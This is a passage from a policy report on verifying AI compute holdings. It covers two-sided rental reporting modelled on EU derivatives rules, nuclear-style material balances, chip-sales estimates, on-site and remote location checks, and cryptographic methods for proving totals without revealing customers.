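**A company doesn't file.** The effect depends on which company it is, and two kinds of omission leave the books in perfect balance.

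| What is missing | Total available | Total owned | What the other reports show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | 4,000 | 10,000 | The larger cloud names the developer as renting 6,000 |
| The larger cloud's report | 8,000 | 10,000 | It rents in 8,000 and rents out at least 6,000, but the other 2,000 could be its own or another customer's |
| The SPV's report | 10,000 | 0 | The specialised cloud names the SPV as its supplier |
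| The 6,000 rental, from both sides' reports | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing, and the larger cloud seems to have 8,000 and the developer none |
| The report of another owner that uses all its own chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing |

The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone regulating developers, because the developer's compute disappears without changing the world total.

**The small company turns out to belong to the developer's group.** The group's total rises from 6,000 to 8,000 H100e, while the world total stays at 10,000. Arithmetic checks can't find this connection, so someone has to trace who controls the small company. If the developer then rents 1,000 of its 6,000 H100e to the small company, the group still has 8,000, but adding up what the two companies rent in would count that 1,000 twice and give 9,000.

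### Why regulators wanted both sides of every derivative

When Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, regulators couldn't tell who owed what to whom on derivatives. Most derivatives were private contracts between two firms, with no central record. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report these contracts to trade repositories, companies that keep databases of trades for regulators.

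In the EU, both parties to a derivative have had to report it since February 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR). The repository that receives their reports pairs them using a unique transaction identifier, a code that both reports include, and then checks whether the details match. If the parties use different repositories, the repositories have to compare records.

Rundle writes in *Reporting for Duty* that months after the start, as few as 3% of trades in some asset classes could be matched. One reason was that firms hadn't agreed who would create the code. According to DerivSource, they were still debating this when reporting began, and the EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), had issued guidance only the day before. Critics quoted in *DTCC and Regis-TR blamed for low futures matching rates* also complained that two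 of the largest repositories were withholding many reports from a shared matching scheme, which made tens of millions of futures reports useless. Regulators eventually made both repositories change this practice.

The first official figures appear to be for February 2019, five years after reporting began. A-Team Insight reports that 86% of trades were paired and 40% matched. Risk.net obtained the data through a freedom of information request, and its article *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes the 40% as a share of all reported swaps. If so, about 46% of trades were paired, but the two reports disagreed on at least one detail. PostTrade 360 notes that most of the industry had expected worse.

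Even the 86% overstates how often two independent records existed. EMIR lets one party file both parties' reports in some circumstances, and those reports are much easier to pair because the same firm wrote them.

### What common formats achieved

New EU rules for reporting derivatives took effect in April 2024. All reports now use the same electronic template, and a standard product code identifies derivatives that have no securities number. The rules also specify which party creates the transaction code and require that party to pass it on by 10:00 UTC the next working day.

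Pairing has since improved a lot. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), one side's report was missing for about 30% of open trades in mid-2024 and for about 10–12% at the end of 2025. For positions, which combine several trades, the share fell from 55% to a similar level. ESMA credits the common formats for much of the improvement.

If 86% of trades paired in 2019, 14% did not, so the latest figure is only slightly better. Much of the recent improvement could be recovery from the disruption of switching formats, though the two figures may cover different sets of trades. The ESMA report also contains no matching rate for derivatives to compare with the 40%, so it is unclear whether paired reports now agree more often.

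A similar EU system covers securities financing, such as loans of shares or bonds against collateral. S&P Global (2025) reports that 35% of transaction codes in that system had no match at the end of 2024, down from 40% in mid-2023. *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026), from the regulator ESMA, describes the number of transactions with one side's report missing as falling but still too high.

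Matching reports should be easier for compute than for derivatives. Derivatives firms file millions of reports with dozens of fields each, and some of those fields, such as a contract's current value, change every day. A large compute rental usually lasts for months or years, and its main details are the two parties, the chip model, the quantity and the dates. But a compute regulator could easily repeat the EU's mistake of starting before anyone had settled who creates the shared code.

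### Is the second report worth its cost?

ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists two-sided reporting as one of the three biggest sources of cost for firms. Most of that cost comes from investigating mismatches rather than from filing. ESMA estimates that its three main transaction-reporting systems cost firms between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey, and the estimate doesn't separate out the cost of the second report. An analyst quoted in Markets Media's *ESMA holds firm on double-sided reporting* said the industry sees the system as a "clunky process" that produces "worthless data".

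ESMA still rejected moving entirely to one-sided reporting. Two independent reports let regulators find errors and missing trades and follow chains of intermediaries, which a compute regulator would also need to do. As a compromise, ESMA recommends that when a financial firm trades with a non-financial company, the financial firm should report for both and be legally liable for the report. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of those required to report but account for less than 10% of trades, so this would spare many companies while removing few independent records. ESMA also wants to combine its three systems into one. In *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*, Linklaters expects this to happen in the second half of 2031 at the earliest.

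In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's rules have always required only one party to report a swap, normally the dealer if only one of them is a dealer. Since 2022, dealers have had to check the repository's records of their open swaps every 30 days, and a party that didn't file must tell the one that did about any errors it finds. These checks should catch a mistyped figure, but they are much less likely to catch a trade that the dealer recorded wrongly in its own books, unless the other party happens to check the record.

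The EU's low matching rates at least revealed a problem. The American system has no matching rate, but that doesn't make its data better. Chris Dingley of the reporting company Abide Financial made this point to Markets Media and argued that the real test would come when one-sided systems had to check their accuracy.

For large compute rentals, separate reports from the provider and the developer are clearly worth the cost. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the developer's 6,000 H100e cost about $105 million a year, and both companies already check the bill. For small accounts, the provider could report alone. It shouldn't report on behalf of large developers, even if it has better records, because the regulator would then have two copies of one company's claim. Well-equipped firms don't always report accurately, either. ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) warns that clearing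 houses and their members, among the most sophisticated firms in the market, often report inconsistently, and that others rely on their data.

Reporting could also be simplified for rentals between subsidiaries of the same group. EMIR lets groups apply to stop reporting internal trades if the parent reports net positions weekly, which ESMA wants to change to monthly. A compute regulator could allow something similar without affecting group totals, because internal rentals cancel out. But it would lose track of which subsidiary had the chips, and would have to reconstruct this if the group sold a subsidiary.

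### A reconciliation procedure for compute

Reconciliation means comparing separate records of the same compute and explaining each difference. A regulator could do it every quarter in six steps.

1. Pair the reports. The supplier creates a code for each rental and gives it to the recipient before either of them files. If a code is missing, software can look for a pair with the same two Legal Entity Identifiers, chip model and start date. Names are a poor way to match records. ESMA plans to relax its checks on one EMIR field, the name of an index, because firms type it in freely and their versions often differ.

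2. Compare the details. The parties, chip model and right to resell should match exactly, while quantities could differ by up to 1% if the provider pools its chips. When the EU expanded its EMIR checks, it allowed no tolerance for 39 of the 61 new fields, according to Mondaq's *When do validations kick in for certain EMIR Refit fields*. The rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) required some fields to match from the first day of reporting and others only two years later. A compute regulator could similarly start with the parties, model and quantity. It should also give quantities and dates separate results, much as *Reconciliation of data by trade repositories* requires separate matching of loans and their collateral. A dispute over a start date then doesn't hide the fact that both sides agree on the number of chips.

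3. Query both sides, starting with the largest differences. Nobody can tell from a mismatch alone which party is wrong, and ESMA notes that a mismatch in a cross-border trade may require regulators in two countries to follow it up. The compute regulator should ask each party for its invoice and allocation records without revealing the other's figure, or one of them may just copy it. If the dispute is about chips that arrived near the end of the quarter, the warehouse receiving reports that Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking against shipping papers could settle the date.

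4. Set deadlines. Reports might be due 30 days after the quarter ends, with queries out by day 35, answers back by day 50 and a total by day 60. The EU's follow-up has been much slower. In one exercise described by ESMA, 18 national regulators were asked to contact 86 reporting entities about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. A year is far too long for compute, given how quickly developers' fleets grow.

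5. Check some of the rentals that match. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of exported chips through every document from the manufacturer to the data centre, because tracing all of them isn't feasible. A regulator could do the same with a sample of matched rentals, in case both sides have reported the same false figure.

6. Keep unresolved differences on record. If the larger cloud still claims 6,000 and the developer 5,500, the database should keep both. Averaging them would give 5,750, which neither company reported and no evidence supports.

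Small differences within the tolerance still need monitoring because they add up. If companies worldwide rented 20 million H100e, a 1% tolerance could allow errors totalling up to 200,000 H100e. Software should check whether one company's differences all go in the same direction. It should also add up the differences while ignoring their plus or minus signs, as ESMA does when it compares how much collateral each side of a trade reports. The two opposite errors of 500 in the chain would then show up as 1,000 H100e in dispute instead of cancelling to zero.

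### Publishing a range

Suppose the larger cloud and the developer still disagree about 500 H100e on day 60.

| Company | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SPV | 0 | 0 |
| Specialised cloud | 0 | 0 |
| Larger cloud | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Small company | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| AI developer | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Total owned | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The highest figures for the five companies add up to 10,500 and the lowest to 9,500, but neither total is possible. Either the cloud provider or the developer has the disputed 500 available, so they can't both have their highest figure or both their lowest. The regulator should therefore take the total from the ownership records instead of adding up the highest or lowest figures.

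Now suppose it is also unclear whether the small company belongs to the developer's group. The group's range becomes 5,500 to 8,000 H100e. The regulator should publish the reasons for the range alongside it, because each uncertainty needs different evidence to resolve. An invoice could settle the disputed 500 H100e, but whether the small company's 2,000 count towards the group's total depends on who controls the company.

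If an owner hasn't filed, the total has to be a range. If the specialised cloud reports renting another 1,000 H100e from an owner that has filed nothing, the total is 10,000 to 11,000 H100e, depending on whether those chips exist. Such ranges cover only compute that at least one company has reported, so finding the rest requires other evidence, such as chip sales and power use.

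## Checking totals against chip sales, sites and power

Two companies' reports can match and still be wrong, as when a cloud provider and a developer both leave out the same rental. Both may gain from the omission, because the developer stays below a reporting threshold and the provider keeps a large customer. The reports can also match if the developer copies a wrong quantity from the provider's invoice.

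Catching these errors requires evidence that the two companies don't control, such as the chipmaker's shipping records, the electricity company's meter readings or an outsider's count of the chips.

### How a material balance works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has relied since the 1970s on an account called a material balance:

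Expected closing stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments − other removals

Inspectors compare the expected stock with a physical count. For provider P's site in Texas, the account for one quarter might look like this.

| | B200s |
|---|---|
| Counted on 30 September | 10,000 |
| Received | +1,200 |
| Shipped to other sites | −400 |
| Retired and scrapped | −45 |
| Expected on 31 December | 10,755 |
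| Counted on 31 December | 10,695 |
| Unaccounted for | 60 |

P is missing 60 chips, or about 150 H100e. It could close the gap by recording them as scrapped, so every scrapped chip needs evidence, such as a recycler's certificate with the chip's serial number. P could also leave a delivery of 1,000 chips out of the account and install them in another building, and the account would still balance. The number of chips received should therefore come from the seller. The IAEA does something similar when it matches one country's reported exports of nuclear material with another's reported imports.

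### Plutonium and measurement error

The IAEA calls the difference between the expected stock and the count "material unaccounted for". In plants that dissolve or grind nuclear material, it is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. Inspectors compare the difference with the expected error and with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

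In a large plant, the measurement error can be much bigger than a significant quantity. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only when it is at least about 3.3 times that error, which is about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Inspectors compensate by closing the balance more often and by using cameras and seals.

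Japan's Tokai plant shows how long a difference can take to explain. In 2003, Japan announced that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. After further study, the authorities attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium had arrived. That left 59 kg unexplained, but nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen.

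### Chips are easier to count but harder to find

Each chip has a serial number, so P can list the 60 missing numbers and an inspector can ask about each one. Chips also don't get left behind in pipes, as nuclear material can during processing. The IAEA counts complete fuel assemblies at a power reactor as individual items and expects none to be missing. A compute inspectorate could also expect a difference of zero.

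It would still need a significant quantity, a threshold for deciding which gaps justify an urgent search. This could be the number of chips that could secretly complete a prohibited training run before the next count. An H100 working at 40% of its 8-bit peak performs about 2.5 × 10²² operations a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 4,000 H100s if inspectors count once a year, or 16,000 if they count every quarter. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, 40 chips would be enough for a year-long run.

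In other ways, chips are harder to account for than plutonium. They are legal to own and resell, and millions were in private hands before anyone thought of registering them. They aren't radioactive, and from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. Almost every country has an agreement that gives the IAEA access to nuclear sites, but no inspectorate has a similar right to enter data centres.

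A material balance also covers only declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The agency has since drawn on much broader information about each country.

The best-documented gap in a chip account is at Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or about 37%, unaccounted for, though Epoch AI's own model allows that none of them were diverted. A proper account would have given the date of the count and listed every transfer.

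### Estimating the world's chips from revenue

In a worldwide balance, the receipts are the chips that manufacturers have sold. Most manufacturers don't publish that number consistently, so Epoch AI estimates it. Its estimate for Nvidia takes three steps.

1. Take Nvidia's revenue from computing products and remove the 1–5% that comes from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about each model's sales.
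3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.

Nvidia had $102.3 billion of computing revenue in the year to January 2025. If 97% of it was from hardware and 80% of the hardware revenue was from H100s and H200s, these two chips brought in about $79 billion. At an average price of $28,200, that is 2.8 million chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 million for 2024. But Epoch AI thinks the average price could have been from $25,000 to $32,000, and this uncertainty alone gives a range of 2.5 to 3.2 million chips.

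In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales of 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October, which allowed a rare check on the method. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model was about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the model's total was about 850,000 H100e too low.

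Manufacturing data could provide another check. In its data on chip components, Epoch AI estimates how many silicon wafers the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped by dividing TSMC's revenue by wafer prices. It also estimates the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to the processor. Its estimates for TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025 were 4–13% above those of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

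Epoch AI calculates how many components AI chips used from its own sales estimates, so these data are not fully independent of those estimates. The comparison could show that the estimated sales would have required more wafers or memory than factories produced, but it would probably miss a moderate underestimate of sales. Chips are also produced before they are sold. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Reuters reported that it had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A balance that started with factory output would have to count those chips as Nvidia's.

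### Assigning the chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's data-centre revenue among companies, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025, it assigns about 21% of it to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

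Converting these shares into chips requires a correction for discounts. If the large buyers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, they get (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. Epoch AI estimates other owners' chips differently. It works out xAI's chips from the capacity of its data centres, and official Nvidia sales to China mostly from the chip models that Nvidia designed for that market.

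Whatever remains goes into a category called "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Nvidia chips make up most of the world's 20 million or so H100e, so "Other" must contain at least 2.5 million, more than OpenAI's estimated use. Because "Other" is a remainder, mistakes made elsewhere also change its size. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. It corrected the error in April 2026.

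### How much could a company hide from the estimate?

Suppose every owner in the world filed a report and the declared total was 16 million H100e, 4 million short of the sales estimate. Retired chips and chips in transit to data centres could explain some of the shortfall, but it would be large enough to justify an investigation.

A shortfall of 500,000 H100e would be very weak evidence of underreporting, because known errors in the estimates have been larger than that. SpaceXAI used an estimated 620,000 H100e or so at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could leave out its whole fleet without causing a clear discrepancy in the world total. People would still notice that omission because SpaceXAI's data centres near Memphis are famous. A less well-known company that left out 100,000 H100e would be much less likely to be caught.

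The estimate also misses chips that their first buyers secretly pass on, because the original sale was genuine. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100e to China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian clouds, so a list of first buyers would place them mostly in "Other".

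The smuggling estimate combines two approaches. One starts from alleged diversions and assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely volumes and gives 700,000. It is encouraging that the results are close, but both approaches use some of the same cases, and nobody knows the detection rate. If it were 80% instead of 25%, the diversion estimate would fall by more than two-thirds.

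A regulator could count chip sales much more accurately than Epoch AI by requiring chipmakers to report every sale with the chips' serial numbers. There are few large AI chip designers, so the total could be almost exact. But China's Huawei is unlikely to report to an American regulator, so its sales would still have to be estimated.

### Checking sites from outside

Power is usually the cheapest evidence to collect about a single site. P's building in Texas has 24 megawatts of IT power, which limits it to about 11,500 B200s. A meter reading can also set a minimum. If the computing equipment draws 16 megawatts and consists entirely of B200 servers, the building must hold at least 7,700 chips, because each accounts for at most about 2,080 watts. Together, these limits place P's stock there between 7,700 and 11,500 chips. That range could rule out a report of 5,000 chips, but couldn't distinguish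 10,000 from 9,000. P could also raise the reading by running other equipment, such as the large electric heaters that data centres already use to test their power supplies.

Epoch AI tested its power-based estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue. It assumed that older chips rented for $2 an hour and newer ones for $3, and that 80% of capacity was rented. On those assumptions, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is good evidence that power figures can be used to estimate the fleet of a company that discloses them honestly.

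Satellite images show a site's buildings, substations and cooling equipment, which limit how much computing it can support, but they can't show its chips. They are most useful for finding large undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that searching for hidden data centres may work for those with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would need about 74 megawatts of IT power. Scher and Thiergart expect the search to be unreliable for smaller sites, particularly as developers learn to train one model across several locations. Their main recommendation is to track chips from the factory.

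### Shipping records and video

An auditor can check the "received" line of a balance against shipping records. If a Malaysian site reports receiving 150 eight-GPU servers and the seller's export filing lists 175, the site has to explain the 25-server difference, or 200 chips. The auditor can also compare the export licence, invoice, air waybill, carrier's tracking data and warehouse log.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these checks as low, because people can forge documents and chips soon become hard to trace. Nvidia's chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a small reseller before they reach a data centre, and American agencies may need a foreign government's help to see the later records. The checks are still worth doing because they would catch careless reporting and would require a forger to make several companies' documents agree.

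Video inspection costs more but lets an auditor see the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms and rate both as medium. In one, fixed cameras film the chips continuously, each within view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. In the other, a staff member carries a camera through the building while an auditor decides where to go and which server to open.

The main danger is a convincing fake video made with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied, and using cameras with a cryptographic identity stored in their hardware. These measures make it harder to substitute a false feed, but they don't stop someone from filming a fake server with a genuine camera.

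### How many serial numbers to check

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection highly, although it is labour-intensive and intrusive. Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from P's list and ask to see those chips, so they don't need to check every one.

If a share p of the listed chips is missing, each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding the chip in place. The probability that n checks all find their chips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% missing and 59 checks, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

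| Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage shortage depends very little on the size of the fleet, unless the sample is a large part of it. Large fleets therefore need few extra checks, but a clean result can miss more chips in a larger fleet. If 59 checks find nothing wrong at a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 50 are missing. With the same result for a fleet of 1 million, nearly 50,000 could be missing. To detect 4,000 missing H100s in that fleet, an inspectorate would have to look for a 0.4% shortage, which takes 748 checks.

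The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips and can recognise replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro indictment. If replicas replaced the missing chips and fooled inspectors half the time, finding a 5% shortage would take 119 checks instead of 59. If the replicas always fooled inspectors, no number of checks would reveal the shortage. Inspectors should therefore switch on the sampled servers and use the secret key built into each chip to verify its identity.

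Inspectors also have to sample in both directions. They have to pick numbers from P's list and look for those chips in the building, to find any that are missing, and pick servers in the building and look for their chips on the list, to find any that are unlisted. Inspecting linked sites at the same time would stop P from moving the same servers between buildings, which nuclear inspectors call "borrowing".

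Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24–48 hours. They rate this as highly effective, because owners would struggle to deliver a chip in time if it were secretly in another country. Their evidence that chips are easy to remove comes from A100s and H100s. Removal may be harder with newer systems such as the GB200, which combines two GPUs and a central processor in one unit.

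### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its location remotely. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

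A slow reply proves much less, since network traffic or an indirect route can delay a signal from a nearby chip. Someone could also take control of the server that measures the delay, or extract the chip's key and use it to answer from somewhere else. The method provides no information about chips in storage or in transit, because they can't answer.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the network of servers. If the network covers a million chips, running it would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year. A basic version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia says it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

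The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require some form of location verification on exported AI chips. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, but it doesn't specify signal delay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as under consideration in September. The full House and the Senate would have to pass it before it could become law and create any legal duty. It wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

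### Registries and declared stocks in an international agreement

Several proposals for international agreements start with a national declaration, much as nuclear safeguards do. Scher and Thiergart propose that each country list its AI data centres, count the chips in them and keep a register of owners and locations. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras could watch the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how soon each part could be ready vary widely.

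| Measure | Their estimate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High feasibility, less than a year | Millions of chips already sold without central tracking |
| Physical inspections | Possible immediately | Governments must admit foreign inspectors |
| Secure location checks built into new chips | At least two years | Protecting the chip's secret key from a powerful state |
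| Separate secure processor fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, about another year to produce and fit | Finding the chips and trusting the device |

The register's high rating makes sense for setting up a database and requiring owners to use it, but filling it accurately would be much harder. New chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so the parties to an agreement could track them from the start. They would have to reconstruct the stock of existing chips from sales records, declarations and searches.

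South Africa is a partly encouraging precedent for this reconstruction. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them before accepting full IAEA inspections in 1991. Inspectors used old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium its plant could have produced, and found the result consistent with the declared stock. But South Africa cooperated and had one main plant to investigate, whereas thousands of companies have bought AI chips.

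Avellar and Grunewald think signal-delay checks could start in about a year, while the estimate for secure location checks is two years. The timelines differ mostly because they assume different kinds of cheaters. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which a method can do even if some smugglers beat it. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

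*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would require monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100 equivalents. Two eight-GPU H100 servers would be exactly at the limit. Large data centres could become monitored facilities, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into such a facility.

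The threshold is so low because the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At 40% of their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would reach the approval limit in nine days and the ban in about two and a half years. They would need about 24 kilowatts of IT power, which an ordinary office building could supply. Satellites and power records would be almost useless for finding a cluster that small, so the treaty would also rely on factory records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

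Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist. They may be too optimistic about the technical side. Millions of chips are already privately owned, and a single missed rack of 72 B200s would equal about 180 H100-equivalents, or 11 times the limit.

### Finding the chips doesn't identify the tenant

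Inspectors could count the chips perfectly and still learn little about who is using them. Suppose P and Z again report a rental of 3,000 B200s instead of 8,000, and list the other 5,000 as spare. The serial numbers will be correct, and location checks will place every chip in Texas. A power meter could expose the lie, because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. If P instead assigned the 5,000 chips to a front company that Z controls, the power reading would match the report. Inspectors would then need P's billing and usage records, and would have to find out who owns the front company.

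## Proving a total without exposing customers

Providers least want to share the records that would expose a front company. P's customer list shows competitors which developers it depends on, and anyone who also knows a customer's bill can work out the price. Z's supplier list could reveal to rivals that it is preparing to train a larger model. If a customer is a defence ministry, its entry may be a state secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance* and consider it the main political obstacle to some international agreements on AI.

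### Who gets to see the list

The simplest option is for a company to give its full records to a regulator that is legally required to keep them secret. Massachusetts does this with the workforce data it collects from large employers. According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*, the state publishes only aggregates, and by law an individual company's report is not a public record. A company could instead show its records to an auditor who publishes only the result, or publish its figures in a sealed form that lets outsiders check the arithmetic.

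| Answer | Who sees customers' names and amounts | How a strange entry gets resolved | What outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with secrecy duties | The regulator's staff | The regulator questions both companies | That the staff count honestly and don't leak |
| Auditor who publishes only the result | The auditor | The auditor asks for invoices | The auditor's skill and independence |
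| Cryptographic proof | Only the companies in each deal | Often nobody can resolve it | That the companies sealed true and complete figures |

A regulator is the best choice within one country, because it can follow up an odd figure and trace who owns a customer. It works much less well between countries, since neither the Chinese nor the American government will give the other a list of its military clusters.

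### Sealing numbers that can still be added

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number, so that its author can't change the number later. Some commitments also let outsiders add up the secret numbers without seeing them. Suppose a provider rents 3,000, 4,000 and 2,000 H100e to three customers. Working in thousands, it picks a secret random number r for each amount x and calculates:

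Commitment = 2ˣ × 3ʳ mod 23

Here "mod 23" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Customer | Amount x (secret) | Random number r (secret) | Commitment (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Combined | 9 | 7 | 12 |

The provider publishes the three commitments, then reveals only the two sums, 9 and 7. Anyone can then check that the product of the commitments, 4 × 2 × 13, and 2⁹ × 3⁷ both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. The sealed amounts therefore match the published total of 9,000 H100e. The check works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

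The random numbers hide the amounts. The first commitment, 4, fits an amount of 3 with a random number of 4, but it also fits an amount of 5 with a random number of 1, so a reader can't tell which amount the provider sealed. With numbers this small, the provider could also seal a 3 and later claim that it had sealed a 5. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair that fits.

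A dishonest provider could still invent a fourth customer with −4,000 H100e, which would lower the total to 5,000. A range proof prevents this by showing that a sealed amount lies within set limits. The provider commits separately to each binary digit of the amount, proves that every digit is 0 or 1, and shows that the digits combine into the sealed amount. With 20 binary digits, the amount must be between 0 and 1,048,575, so a negative amount has no valid proof. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes an earlier protocol called Provisions, which seals the balances of an exchange's customers in this way. Range proofs are a type of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

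These tools suit compute accounts because netting out rentals takes only addition and subtraction. A cloud company that rents in 8,000 H100e and rents out 6,000 could prove that 2,000 are available for its own use while keeping the other two figures sealed. A company that had rented out more than it had would have a negative figure, so it couldn't produce the range proof. A supplier and a customer can also each seal its own record of the rental amount and prove that the difference between the two is zero.

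### A sum across three providers

In the example above, one company knows all the amounts. If several companies each know only their own amounts, secure multi-party computation lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures.

Suppose providers P, Q and R rent 8,000, 7,000 and 5,000 H100s to Z. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking shares, chosen so that the last five digits of their sum equal the figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

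| | Share held by P | Share held by Q | Share held by R | Last five digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From P | 41,300 | 92,600 | 74,100 | 8,000 |
| From Q | 15,800 | 60,500 | 30,700 | 7,000 |
| From R | 88,200 | 27,400 | 89,400 | 5,000 |
| Published by each holder | 45,300 | 80,500 | 94,200 | 20,000 |

P's three shares, for example, add up to 208,000, and keeping only the last five digits gives 8,000. Each provider then adds up the shares it holds and publishes the last five digits of the sum. The three published numbers add up to 220,000, and the last five digits of that sum give the total number of chips Z rents, 20,000. P received a share of 15,800 from Q, but P can learn nothing about Q's figure from that share alone, because Q chose it at random.

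This could solve the problem of a developer that stays below the reporting threshold at every provider, but only if the providers know they have the same customer. In the earlier example, the account at Q was in a subsidiary's name and the account at R was in a reseller's. The providers would have to trace both accounts to Z before including their compute in the sum.

### Boston's pay gap

The best-documented use of this method for a joint total is a study of pay in Greater Boston. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) report in *PETs in Practice* that local companies had promised to contribute salary data but worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing it, as did the outside organisations that might have held the data for them. Boston University proposed multi-party computation as a solution. It took two years to get from the idea to the first study, largely because companies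 needed time to trust the method.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the calculation. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, sends the disguised totals to the university and sends the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds the random numbers together and gives the university only their sum. The university subtracts it from the sum of the disguised totals, which leaves the companies' combined pay.

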